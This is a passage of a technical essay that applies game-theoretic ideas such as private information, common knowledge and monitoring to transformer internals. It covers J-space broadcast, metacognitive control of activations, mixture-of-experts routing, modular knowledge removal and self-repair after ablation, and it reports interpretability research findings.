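A limited workspace should also make its contents compete. When the model had to hold two unrelated concepts while copying a sentence, they appeared together about as often as expected by chance. But when it had to hold a concept while working out a sum, and either the concept or the answer was present, the other was also present only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent expected by chance. Adding the concept also reduced the proportion of trials in which the correct answer ranked highly in J-space from 95 to 72 per cent. So there is some competition, but it seems to depend on the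 task.

The original theory also predicted that the brain would have dedicated workspace neurons, but J-space has no dedicated units, only directions in the same stream that carries everything else. This makes it harder to treat the workspace as a public channel between separate players, because the division is between kinds of content rather than between components. A single head could read directions both inside and outside J-space.

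The remaining difference is recurrence. In the brain, loops of connections sustain the contents of the workspace and return them to the processors that produced them. A transformer has no such loops within a single pass. Dehaene and Naccache say that it may partly compensate because successive layers can perform successive steps of a computation, and the text it generates becomes input for its next pass. They still consider it a key difference that a transformer's activity does not continue without input.

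Outside researchers can't repeat the swaps on Claude, because its weights aren't public. But Anthropic has released code for the lens, and people can use an interactive version to apply it to open models.

### What models can report and control

Another way to find out which content is widely available is to test which internal directions a model can describe or change. In neurofeedback experiments, people see a score based on their own brain activity and try to change that activity. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method for Llama and Qwen models.

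Researchers tested whether a model could report and control its activity along a chosen direction in the residual stream. They labelled sentences 0 or 1 according to where the model's activity lay along that direction. To test reporting, they showed the model a series of labelled sentences and asked it to label a new one. To test control, they asked it to produce activity that matched a given label, either by writing its own sentence or while processing a sentence they had chosen.

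The models did best with a direction that separated moral from immoral behaviour. With directions that had no clear meaning, they generally did better when activity varied more along the direction. Their control was much weaker when the researchers chose the sentence. They also reported their activity less accurately than an ideal observer could have. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor and control a "metacognitive space" with far fewer dimensions than the full stream. This resembles the finding that only a small part of a concept's representation supports reports about it. But the study predates the Jacobian lens, so it can't show whether the two spaces coincide.

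*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) raises a serious objection. A person who read the labelled sentences could work out that the labels were about morality and then label or write new sentences correctly. The model could do the same without using special information about its own activity. The paper argues that a proper test needs "privileged access", meaning that the target must be something that the model's internal states encode but that an observer can't reliably recover from the text.

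In their stricter test, from September 2026, the model had to write the same sentence 50 times while trying to raise a score between 0 and 100. The score came from a probe, a simple classifier that read the model's activity, and the researchers didn't tell the model what the probe measured. For sentences about films, one version of the test rewarded activity associated with positive sentiment, another rewarded the opposite, and a third gave random scores.

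The test covered four open models, three datasets and five depths, and used both the probe and the model's own description of the sentence. In 45 of 120 comparisons, the results differed significantly in the expected direction, but every effect was small. More than half of the significant results came from the sentiment dataset, where the probe's estimate of positive sentiment in the middle layers rose over time even when the scores were random. Aoki and colleagues say that passing their test would show that a model has privileged control, but that failing it wouldn't prove that the model lacks this ability.

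Privileged access differs from private information between components because it compares a whole model with an outside observer. The injectivity results also complicate this comparison, since the text determines all the model's activity, and someone with the weights and enough computing power could calculate whatever the probe measured. An ordinary reader of the conversation is at a disadvantage because they lack the weights or can't do the calculation.

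Planting a concept directly in the stream avoids much of this difficulty, because the concept doesn't appear in the question. Claude's success at naming planted concepts is therefore better evidence that its reports can draw on internal states. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding in other models. After reading a false claim that New York was the capital of France, for example, a model might represent both "New York" and "Paris". The models could often predict the relative strength of such competing representations better than chance, and their predictions changed when the researchers amplified one of the representations.

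Evidence that Claude can control J-space is less clear. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in J-space. But mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in J-space almost as often as asking the model to focus on it. The instruction may therefore have worked mostly because it mentioned the concept.

In a more informative experiment, researchers asked the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python. They measured both the presence of "Python" in J-space and how Python-like the code appeared in the rest of the stream. They ran similar tests with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters. The instruction usually raised the J-space measure by several standard deviations but moved the other measure by no more than about one. Text that actually had the imagined property moved the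 other measure by three to six. An instruction can therefore change what the model broadcasts while leaving most of its record of the text intact.

### Broadcast and common knowledge

A public announcement makes its content common knowledge. Whether broadcasting a concept does the same depends on what counts as a component's signal. If the signal is the whole stream vector, the injectivity results imply that the prompt is already common knowledge among the components that read the vector, so broadcasting adds no common knowledge. If the signal includes only the distinctions a component can use, a concept can be available to many components without being common knowledge.

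Suppose a stream can contain a strong signal for France, a weak signal for France or a signal for China. Component A can distinguish France from China but can't distinguish the strong France signal from the weak one. Component B can distinguish the strong France signal from the other two, but can't distinguish the weak France signal from the China signal.

| State | A's signal | B's signal |
|---|---|---|
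| Strong France | France | France |
| Weak France | France | Unclear |
| China | China | Unclear |

When the signal for France is strong, both components can identify the country, so in the formal sense both know that it is France. But A receives the same input whether the signal is strong or weak, and when it is weak, B can't rule out China. A therefore doesn't know that B knows, so it is not common knowledge that the country is France. It would be if B could also identify France from the weak signal.

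The swap experiments suggest that signal strength matters, because swaps worked less often when the original concept was only weakly present. They don't show that components differ the way A and B do. An answer might fail to change because the relevant component couldn't read the new concept, or because it relied on information outside J-space.

Common knowledge matters to players when the best action for each depends on what the others will do, and therefore on what they know. Nothing in these experiments requires a component to predict the others, since training has already set how each responds. After the swap from France to China, the answers about the capital, language and continent agree because the operations that produce them use the same concept. They would agree even if nothing in the network represented that other components had received the concept.

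## Whether learned routing creates differences in information

Some transformers replace a single MLP block with parallel sub-networks called experts. The case for private information is more direct for experts than for heads or neurons, because the router determines whether each expert receives the stream vector at a given position.

### How a router selects experts

The router multiplies the stream vector $x$ by a matrix with one row per expert, which gives each expert a score $s_i$. It then selects the $k$ experts with the highest scores. Each selected expert processes $x$, and the layer adds a weighted sum of their outputs to the stream:

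$$y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}.$$

Here $S$ is the set of selected experts and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. If $k$ is 2 and four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, the first two run with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two have no effect on the result.

If a layer has 64 experts, selects two for each token and spreads the load evenly, each expert processes about 3 per cent of the tokens (2/64). Most of the experiments below use open models that are less selective. OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts, and Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 of 128.

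Suppose a router sends the two red cards in the four-card example to expert A and the two black cards to expert B, and each expert gets the whole face of any card it receives as input. Expert A can distinguish red-high (1) from red-low (2), but it receives neither black card (3 or 4), so it can't distinguish those two. Its information partition is {1}, {2}, {3,4}, and expert B's is {1,2}, {3}, {4}. Each expert can distinguish states that the other can't, and this difference doesn't depend on tiny numerical gaps.

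### How long the differences last

The difference in information is limited to one layer at one position. The vector that the unselected experts did not receive stays in the residual stream, along with the selected experts' outputs, and the next layer can use both.

Attention also gives an expert information about tokens that other experts processed. When the router selects an expert for the fiftieth token, the expert receives a vector that already contains information from the first 49. If that vector determines the whole text so far, as the injectivity results suggest, the expert has all the information in that text. The injectivity proof doesn't directly cover these models, because it requires smooth functions and a router's selection changes abruptly when two scores cross.

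An expert with a load of 3 per cent runs once every 32 tokens on average. If selection were random, only about 4 per cent of experts would still be unused after 100 tokens. If we treat an expert as one player across the whole text, the information it lacks would therefore mostly be the latest few dozen tokens. Real routers select experts based on content, so some experts go unused for much longer.

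An expert's weights can also contain facts that other parts lack. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reports that switching off selected experts left the model GLM-4.5-Air unable to answer 69 of 381 questions in any language. Like the weights of ordinary layers, an expert's weights are the same for every prompt, so they don't refine the expert's partition. But the facts in them can enter the stream only if the router selects the expert.

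The router's choice, a third possible source of private information, depends only on the vector. Later layers still have access to the vector, so a list of the selected experts would in principle give them no new information. Patterns of expert use may still reveal something to outsiders. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) points to security research that treats these patterns as a possible leak of users' queries.

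### What the router can't compare

The router selects experts before they run, and training measures only the results of the experts that ran. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how good these choices are. They took Qwen3-30B-A3B's correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. For each token, they replaced the set of experts selected in the last layer with 32 alternative sets of the same size and measured the probability the model gave to the solution's next token.

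On 79 per cent of tokens, the alternatives gave the correct next token an average probability above 0.9, so the choice hardly mattered. On the hardest 7 per cent, where the average was 0.5 or less, the router's selection was the best of the 33 only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a random pick. The best selection gave the correct token an average probability of 0.61, compared with 0.40 for the router's selection.

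This gap overstates what a better router could achieve, because it comes from choosing the best of 33 options in hindsight. But retraining only the last layer's router, which has less than 0.001 per cent of the model's parameters, changed results on competition mathematics.

Each expert's output depends only on its weights and on the vector that the router also receives, so the router's information partition is fine enough to determine that output. But the router has to choose experts without seeing their outputs, like an employer who has to hire without seeing the candidates' work. It lacks usable information because it can compute only a linear score and gets no training signal about what the unselected experts would have produced.

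### What experts specialise in

If each expert handled one subject, a medical expert might never process a legal text. The evidence points to a less tidy division.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used a language model to describe hundreds of experts from the passages where each contributed most. They then tested 30 of OLMoE's experts on new prompts. An expert usually ranked among the top contributors on prompts written to match its description, but on prompts written for other experts, the router didn't select it in 80 per cent of cases. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than covering whole subjects.

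An expert may have several such tasks. For each expert, *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) identified the 20 internal features that best predicted when the router would select it, and grouped them by meaning. An expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. The features of a single-subject expert would all fall into one group, and random features would fall into about 17.

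Both the token and its context affect which experts the router chooses. In gpt-oss-20b, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that the word "apple" activated many of the same experts in everyday text and in computer code in the first layer, but fewer in later layers. They attribute this to the router being a linear map, which gives similar vectors similar scores, and to vectors reflecting more of the context as depth increases. The language of the text can also affect the choice. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that 56 per cent of experts in a Qwen model showed a preference between Hebrew and English, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

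*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. In six models, the researchers identified the 6.25 per cent of expert neurons in each layer that contributed most to processing each kind of text, such as medicine or code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 per cent. The neurons for one kind of text were concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also contained neurons for other kinds.

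An expert therefore probably misses scattered tokens from most texts rather than a whole subject. This makes it easier for the missed information to reach the expert later, since almost any long text contains some tokens that the router sends to it.

### Removing and swapping experts

Removing an expert shows whether the model's predictions depend on it. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, disabled up to seven of the eight experts that OLMoE selects for a token. In the layers they tested from the first to the tenth, removing seven raised the prediction loss by less than 0.083 nats on average. In the last layer, removing two raised it by 0.155 nats and removing seven by 0.431 nats. Early experts may each receive tokens that others don't, but the model seldom depends on what any one of them does with a token.

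There are exceptions. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), removing just three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B badly damages the model. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) explains the damage by showing that, without these experts, attention heads stop directing most of their attention to the first token. The three experts matter because they maintain a pattern that attention relies on, so the damage isn't evidence that they have information other parts lack.

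In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) changed which experts ran in Qwen3-30B-A3B by adding a bonus to one expert's router score in each of a series of layers. They did not directly edit the experts' inputs. In one test, the model continued computer code after a colon that introduces a variable's type, while they promoted the experts that usually process colons in clock times. Digits rose from 9 to 79 per cent of the characters the model wrote, compared with 2 per cent when they promoted random experts.

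Changing the topic was harder. Promoting the experts that most often process Chinese religious words made English religious words about seven times as likely as promoting random experts did. But the English words still had a total probability below 1 per cent, and the text hardly changed. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that digits keep appearing because each one makes another more likely. Promoting the clock-time experts for only the first four tokens raised the share of digits to 60 per cent.

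The clock-time experts could thus act on a vector that the router would not normally have sent them. The bonus also gave the promoted expert about 96 per cent of the total weight, compared with the usual 42 per cent or so for a top-ranked expert. At that normal weight, the religion expert still made religious words 3.45 times as likely as in the unaltered model, so the effect wasn't due only to the extra weight.

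### Whether load balancing creates a conflict

Routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others with little training and slows down the hardware. Many developers therefore add a penalty for uneven use. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives the common form:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i,$$

where $n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts and one selected per token, an even load makes $n\sum f_i P_i$ equal to 1. Sending every token to one expert with certainty makes it 4.

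The two parts of this loss can conflict. Suppose that using a single expert would lower the task loss by 0.02. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the penalty rises by 0.03, so training favours an even load. If $\lambda$ is 0.005, the penalty rises by only 0.015, so training favours the single expert. However, *OLMoE* (2024) found that a penalty with a weight of 0.01 improved the model's predictions, although it suggests that the penalty may also have limited specialisation.

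Two aims can conflict without any conflict between players. A firm may want both high output and low overtime even if all its employees want the same thing. Similarly, the router and the experts are still a team because training adjusts all the model's weights to reduce the same total loss.

The penalty can still affect how the router uses information. If it applies within small batches and a batch contains only code, the router has to spread code across all the experts. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) argues that this prevents experts from specialising in a subject. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove in a simplified case that balancing pushes the router to ignore what the tokens' vectors have in common. They find signs of this in gpt-oss-20b but not in models that balance the load without a penalty.

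Those models instead add an adjustable number to each expert's score, lowering it for overused experts and raising it for underused ones. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) reports that this gave better predictions and a more even load in models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. This comes closer to a separate objective, because the adjustment rule responds to load, not to the prediction loss. The rule and the numbers it adjusts might count as a separate agent under Kenton and colleagues' test. But the rule works only during training and has no information that it could benefit from hiding.

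### Attention as routing between positions

A router determines which components process a vector, and attention determines which positions a head draws on. Both turn scores into weights, but ordinary attention has no cut-off, so a position that scores 10 points below another still gets about 1/22,000 of its weight.

Two heads in the same layer can therefore receive very different mixtures of the earlier text. The difference needn't last, because both heads add their results to the residual stream at the current position. The vectors they drew on also stay at their own positions, where heads in the next layer can read them.

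### Several streams instead of one

Some recent designs change the shared stream itself. Hyper-connections replace the single vector at each position with several parallel ones. If the rows of a matrix $X_\ell$ hold these streams at layer $\ell$, the update is

$$X_{\ell+1} = H_{\text{res}}X_\ell + H_{\text{post}}^{\top}\,F_\ell(H_{\text{pre}}X_\ell).$$

The row $H_{\text{pre}}$ combines the streams into one input vector for the layer $F_\ell$, $H_{\text{post}}$ distributes the layer's output among the streams, and $H_{\text{res}}$ mixes the streams with one another. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model with four streams, in which these mixtures vary from token to token.

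With two streams, one layer might read mainly the first and another mainly the second. They would then receive different vectors even at the same position. But all the heads in one layer would still share an input, so any difference in information would be between layers.

Mixing also reduces the separation between streams. *mHC* (2025) introduced a version in which the entries of $H_{\text{res}}$ are never negative and each row and column sums to 1. Suppose two streams hold 6 and 2, and at each step each stream keeps 90 per cent of its own value and adds 10 per cent of the other's. After one step, they hold 5.6 and 2.4. After ten steps with no new output from the layers, the gap falls from 4 to about 0.4. A trained model could preserve the gap by mixing less. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) trains different streams on different objectives,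 which removes the usual reason for treating all the weights as a team.

Attention Residuals take another approach, letting each layer choose among the outputs of earlier layers. *Depth Memory* (2026) writes the input to layer $\ell$ as

$$a_\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1} \alpha_{\ell,i}\,v_i,$$

where $v_0$ is the token's embedding, $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$, and the weights $\alpha_{\ell,i}$ add up to 1. In an ordinary stream, a layer receives only the running total. Here it can give more weight to layer 3's output than to layer 7's.

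This allows more selective reading, but it hides nothing completely, because every earlier output gets some weight and remains available to later layers. The selection can also be weak. *Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo and Cai, 2026) studied a version in which layers choose among running totals instead of separate outputs. In deep layers, the largest weight was only about 0.2, but it rose to about 0.6 when layers chose among the changes that each earlier step had made. Large models now combine such designs with experts. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes one that adds outputs together within blocks of four transformer layers and lets later layers choose among the blocks.

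### Confining knowledge to chosen parameters

In all these designs, training determines what goes where. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way for developers to choose instead. The network processes each example normally, but during training a mask blocks some of the weight changes, so that examples about one subject update only the parts the developer chose for that subject.

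In one experiment, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructed them. Cloud and colleagues routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the rest, and added a penalty that favoured small values. A separate decoder that read only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4, so for practical purposes those five digits were in one cell of its partition. The main decoder, which read both halves, could reconstruct all ten digits.

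They also trained a language model to represent California in a single dimension of its residual stream in the middle layers. That dimension also came to represent related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", although the researchers hadn't routed them. Any component could still read the dimension, so confining the concept to a known place didn't make it private.

Later versions aim to make knowledge removable. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Wikipedia, confined its knowledge of biology to certain heads and neurons, and then deleted those parts. The model needed 92 million tokens of further training to recover that knowledge, compared with 13 million after a standard method of making a trained model forget.

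In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each restricted subject its own small module, with no learned router. In a test on children's stories, removing the module for one topic left the model about as good at that topic as an ordinary model after 61 per cent of its training. For a model that had never trained on the topic, the equivalent figure was 65 per cent. Removing a module still closely matched filtering the topic out of the training data in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Relocating knowledge that a model already has is harder, and *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) reports only partial success.

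When one of these modules is switched on, it writes to the same stream as everything else, so other components can use its output. Switching it off removes its knowledge from the whole model. The important difference in access is between people, because a developer could give virologists a version with the virology module and everyone else a version without it.

### Experts with different owners

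*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model designed for organisations that can't share their data. Each organisation starts with a copy of the same public model and trains one new expert, plus that expert's row of the router's matrix, on its own documents. Everything else stays fixed so that the new expert learns to work with the public one. The developers then combine the experts and stack their router rows, without anyone needing access to all the data.

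The researchers simulated seven closed collections, including news, code and academic papers. On average, the combined model scored 41 per cent higher than the public model in relative terms. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks, so an owner can withdraw their data by removing their expert.

The documents are private information in the ordinary sense, because their owner can read them and the other participants can't. However, the expert can reveal some of their text. The researchers gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and counted how many documents each model could continue almost word for word. The public model, which hadn't seen the documents, did this for 0.1 per cent of them. The rate was 1.6 per cent for a model trained on them directly and 0.7 per cent for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert. For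 sensitive data, the researchers recommend a training method that formally limits such leaks.

The private information therefore belongs to the owner, who knows what the documents contain, decides whether to contribute an expert, and may gain or lose from that decision. The expert makes no such decision, and its output enters the shared stream whenever the router selects it.

Owners could also exploit what they know if their interests conflicted. Suppose a model's operator paid owners for each token their experts processed, which FlexOlmo doesn't assume. If an owner's expert scored 2 on a token and a rival's scored 3, the owner could double every number in its expert's router row, raising the score to 4 and winning the token. The operator would find it hard to tell whether the high score reflected relevant training data, because the owner wouldn't have to show anyone that data.

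## Whether one part could detect another's deviation

An operator who suspects an expert's owner of inflating router scores can keep records and stop paying the owner. For one component of a network to hold another to account, it would likewise need a signal of what the other did, a memory of it and a way to respond. These let players sustain cooperation in repeated games.

A trained component always follows the rule set by its weights, so it never deviates on its own. Researchers can make it deviate by ablation, which means replacing its output with a substitute such as zeros or its output on another prompt. How later components respond is the closest available evidence on whether a network's parts monitor one another.

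### What a sum reveals about its parts

Suppose components A and B in the same layer each normally write 0.5 along the direction (1, 0). A later neuron reads along that direction and gets 1. The table compares this with the case where B writes along (0, 1) instead.

| What happens | A writes | B writes | Reading when they share a direction | Vector when they use separate directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
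| Both write as usual | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| A fails | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, 0.5) |
| B fails | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) |
| B makes up for A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | (0.2, 0.8) |

When A and B write to the same direction, a reading of 0.5 could mean that either one failed, and a reading of 1 doesn't show that both wrote their usual amounts. Every reader of that direction gets the same ambiguous number, as under imperfect public monitoring.

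When A and B write in separate directions, the vector preserves each one's contribution. A neuron reading along (1, 0) then receives only A's contribution, but one reading along (1, 1) still receives the total. An attention head reads many directions, so it could respond to A and B separately if its weights kept the two contributions separate.

Real components also write different amounts for different prompts. If A normally writes nothing on some prompts, a reading of 0 could be a failure or correct behaviour. An observer with unlimited computing power could often tell that something was wrong, because almost surely no prompt would normally produce the disturbed stream vector. But if A and B write in the same direction, a shortfall in A leaves the same vector as an equal shortfall in B, and no observer could tell from that vector which component had failed.

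Later components receive only the sum of earlier outputs, but a researcher can record each component's output before the network adds it to the stream. The researcher can then calculate the component's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises or lowers the final score of a word.

### What happens when an earlier part fails

The names task in GPT-2 small provided early evidence that later parts respond to a failure. The model has to complete a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary", and three mover heads do most of the name-copying. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) replaced these heads' outputs with averages over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names, which removed the information about who was who but kept the grammar. The model's margin (its score for the correct name minus its score for the other name) fell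 by only 5 per cent.

The researchers then found eight "backup" heads that were doing the copying. Before the ablation, four of them had closely resembled the mover heads. The others had behaved in various ways, such as copying both names equally.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same response in more detail. Removing the mover heads reduced the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' combined direct effect rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backup heads at their original outputs reduced the margin by a further 0.57, so the increase in their effect was supporting the answer. Removing more of the mover heads made the increase larger.

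The response depended on which heads were removed. Gong and colleagues ranked the remaining heads by how much more important they became after the removal. This ranking identified the known backup heads with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they removed other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for the damage they caused, the score was 0.40.

Ablating whole layers has similar effects in larger models. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest when a middle layer was ablated, and they then restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

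Repair is less consistent on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several families of models. For many later heads, the rest of the model made up for part of the loss on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, so removing the head improved the prediction.

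### Detection or a fixed response

McGrath and colleagues use two simple functions to show how different mechanisms can hide a component's removal. Let $u$ be what an earlier component should write, $x$ what it does write, and $f$ the later response, so that the total is $y = x + f$. The two possibilities are

$$f = -x \quad\text{(erasure)}, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad\text{(self-repair)}.$$

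The self-repair function has to compare what the earlier component wrote with what it should have written, so it detects a deviation. Erasure doesn't require this comparison, but partial erasure can look like repair. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a later component that always cancels 70 per cent of an earlier one's effect. If the earlier component contributes 1, the total is 0.3. Removing the earlier component also removes the cancellation, so the total falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

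GPT-2 small contains heads that work roughly like this. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes one that lowers the score of a word when earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", the head makes a second "love" less likely and so makes "war" more likely. In the names task, it lowers the score of the name that the mover heads raise, and lowers it less when those heads are removed. This head and a similar one account for 39 per cent of the repair in that task.

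McDougall and colleagues found that the mover heads' output makes the backup heads attend less to the copied name, so the backup heads copy the name more strongly when that output is missing.

Even layer normalisation can produce apparent repair. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream vector shorter, and normalisation then enlarges everything that remains. Suppose a word has a score of 10, of which a head directly contributes 0.5. If removing the head enlarges the rest by 2 per cent, the new score is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that this offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect in many layers. It can't explain most of what the backup heads do, because when Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors fixed, those heads kept about 80 per cent of their increased importance.

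Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested whether later components switch on after a failure or respond in proportion to what they receive. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the correct answer. The researchers moved these neurons' activity in steps from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) to its value for a matching statement with the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$). They then fitted a straight line to each later component's contribution to the correct answer:

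$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

For one neuron in Mistral, both numbers are about −0.40 on true statements. Its contribution is therefore −0.80 in the normal model, −0.40 when the signal is halfway between the two values, and 0 when the signal is fully reversed. The neuron already pushes against the correct answer in the normal model and pushes less as the signal weakens, which someone running an ablation study might mistake for compensation.

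Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes that reliably differed from zero, and 52 of these opposed the signal in the same way. The lines also predicted intermediate steps that the researchers had not used to fit them, with a typical error of 9 per cent of each component's range. Curves predicted those steps better, so the response isn't exactly linear, but it is smooth and shows no sign of a switch. In the names task, seven of the ten later heads the researchers tested followed the same pattern, including five backup heads. The evidence comes from only these two tasks, and the lines fail when the signal moves far outside its normal range.

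A smooth, fixed response could still be a form of monitoring, since a player's strategy can also be a fixed rule. A better test is whether the response differs between a failure of the earlier component and an ordinary case in which that component had nothing to write. The backup heads' response probably doesn't differ in this way. Rushing and Nanda note that these heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text, when no component has been removed. The heads also began copying names in the test sentences when the researchers gave them the stream vector that the mover heads normally read.

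Rushing and Nanda suggest that mover heads and backup heads both respond to a signal that a name needs copying, and that the mover heads usually act first and cancel it. If so, a backup head can detect that the name still needs copying, but not whether another head has failed to copy it. The idea doesn't cover every component, since the heads that continue repeated passages don't seem to have such backups.

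### Failures that leave little trace

Redundancy makes the failure of one component harder to notice from the output. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026), removing redundant components one at a time from models trained to sort lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. A later component that received only their combined result would have little evidence that any one of them had failed.

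Researchers can overlook backups too, even though they can separate every contribution. Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a completely dormant backup can have the same activity and derivative as an irrelevant component, and removing either one alone can have no effect. The difference appears only after someone removes the component that the backup would replace.

### Memory and response during a text

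Within a single pass, the computation at a given position resembles a game in which players move only once, in order, and later players see a noisy public signal of the earlier moves.

Generating text token by token is closer to repeated play. Models usually cache the keys and values that their heads computed at earlier positions, to avoid recomputing them. The cache is a kind of memory, and a head in layer 10 can use it to read traces of what layer 3 wrote several tokens earlier.

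The memory still runs only from earlier layers to later ones, so layer 3 can't read what layer 10 wrote. Players in repeated games normally remember at least their own moves, but a head has no direct record of its own past output, because its keys and values are computed from vectors that entered its layer before it wrote anything. Every layer has access to the text, but each token is produced by the whole network and doesn't show which components were responsible for it.

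A model can nevertheless respond to its own mistakes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) added a direction for an unrelated concept to the stream while models answered questions. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while the added direction represented body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again.

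The model restarted in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 disturbed answers, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8 per cent of all disturbed answers. It restarted in none of 7,892 undisturbed answers. Four smaller models restarted successfully less than 1 per cent of the time.

The off-topic text itself triggered much of the self-correction. When the researchers gave an undisturbed model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases. But the text didn't fully explain how the model stayed on topic afterwards. Under the same disturbance, the model's own continuation after a correction improved about twice as much as a continuation from an equally long on-topic opening. Internal activity also contributed to self-correction, since switching off 26 directions associated with it reduced restarts by a quarter.

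This is a memory of past conduct and a response to it, but both belong to the whole model. The experiment doesn't show that one component identified another as the source of the problem. The restart also didn't affect that source, because the researchers kept adding the unwanted direction. A punishment couldn't teach a component to avoid provoking it while the model writes, because the component's weights stay fixed.

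### What training observes

Weights do change during training. Backpropagation works backwards from the loss, using the chain rule to calculate how each weight affects it. This solves much of the credit assignment problem, which is working out how each part contributed to a joint result.

It doesn't necessarily identify who failed, however. Suppose A and B write amounts $a$ and $b$ along the same direction, the correct total is 1, and the loss is $L = (1 - a - b)^2$. A writes its usual 0.5, but B has dropped from 0.5 to 0. The derivatives are

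$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -2(1 - 0.5) = -1.$$

With a step size of 0.25, training raises both amounts by 0.25, so A now writes 0.75 and B writes 0.25. The total is correct again, but A now writes half of B's share as well as its own. Both amounts rise equally because a little more from either would reduce the error equally, and the update doesn't depend on how much each was supposed to write.

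The same is true of any two components in one layer that write at the same position. Since the stream adds their outputs, a small change in the stream vector affects the loss equally whichever component made it. Their weights can still receive different updates, because each weight's derivative also depends on the component's input and the direction it writes in. If B had been inactive on this example, its weights might not have changed.

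All this information goes to the optimiser, the program that updates the weights. The optimiser has nearly perfect monitoring, since it can use every component's output and every weight's effect on the loss. Some optimisers also have a form of memory, because they keep running averages of past derivatives. But no component receives a derivative as input. On the next pass, each component applies its new weights to a new stream vector, with no record of what it or any other component did before.

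A player could instead be a component together with its update rule, as in some of the training games. Such a player would learn how its own output affected the loss, but not what any other player had done. If it received only a common reward, as coagents do, that reward would be an imperfect public signal of all the players' behaviour.

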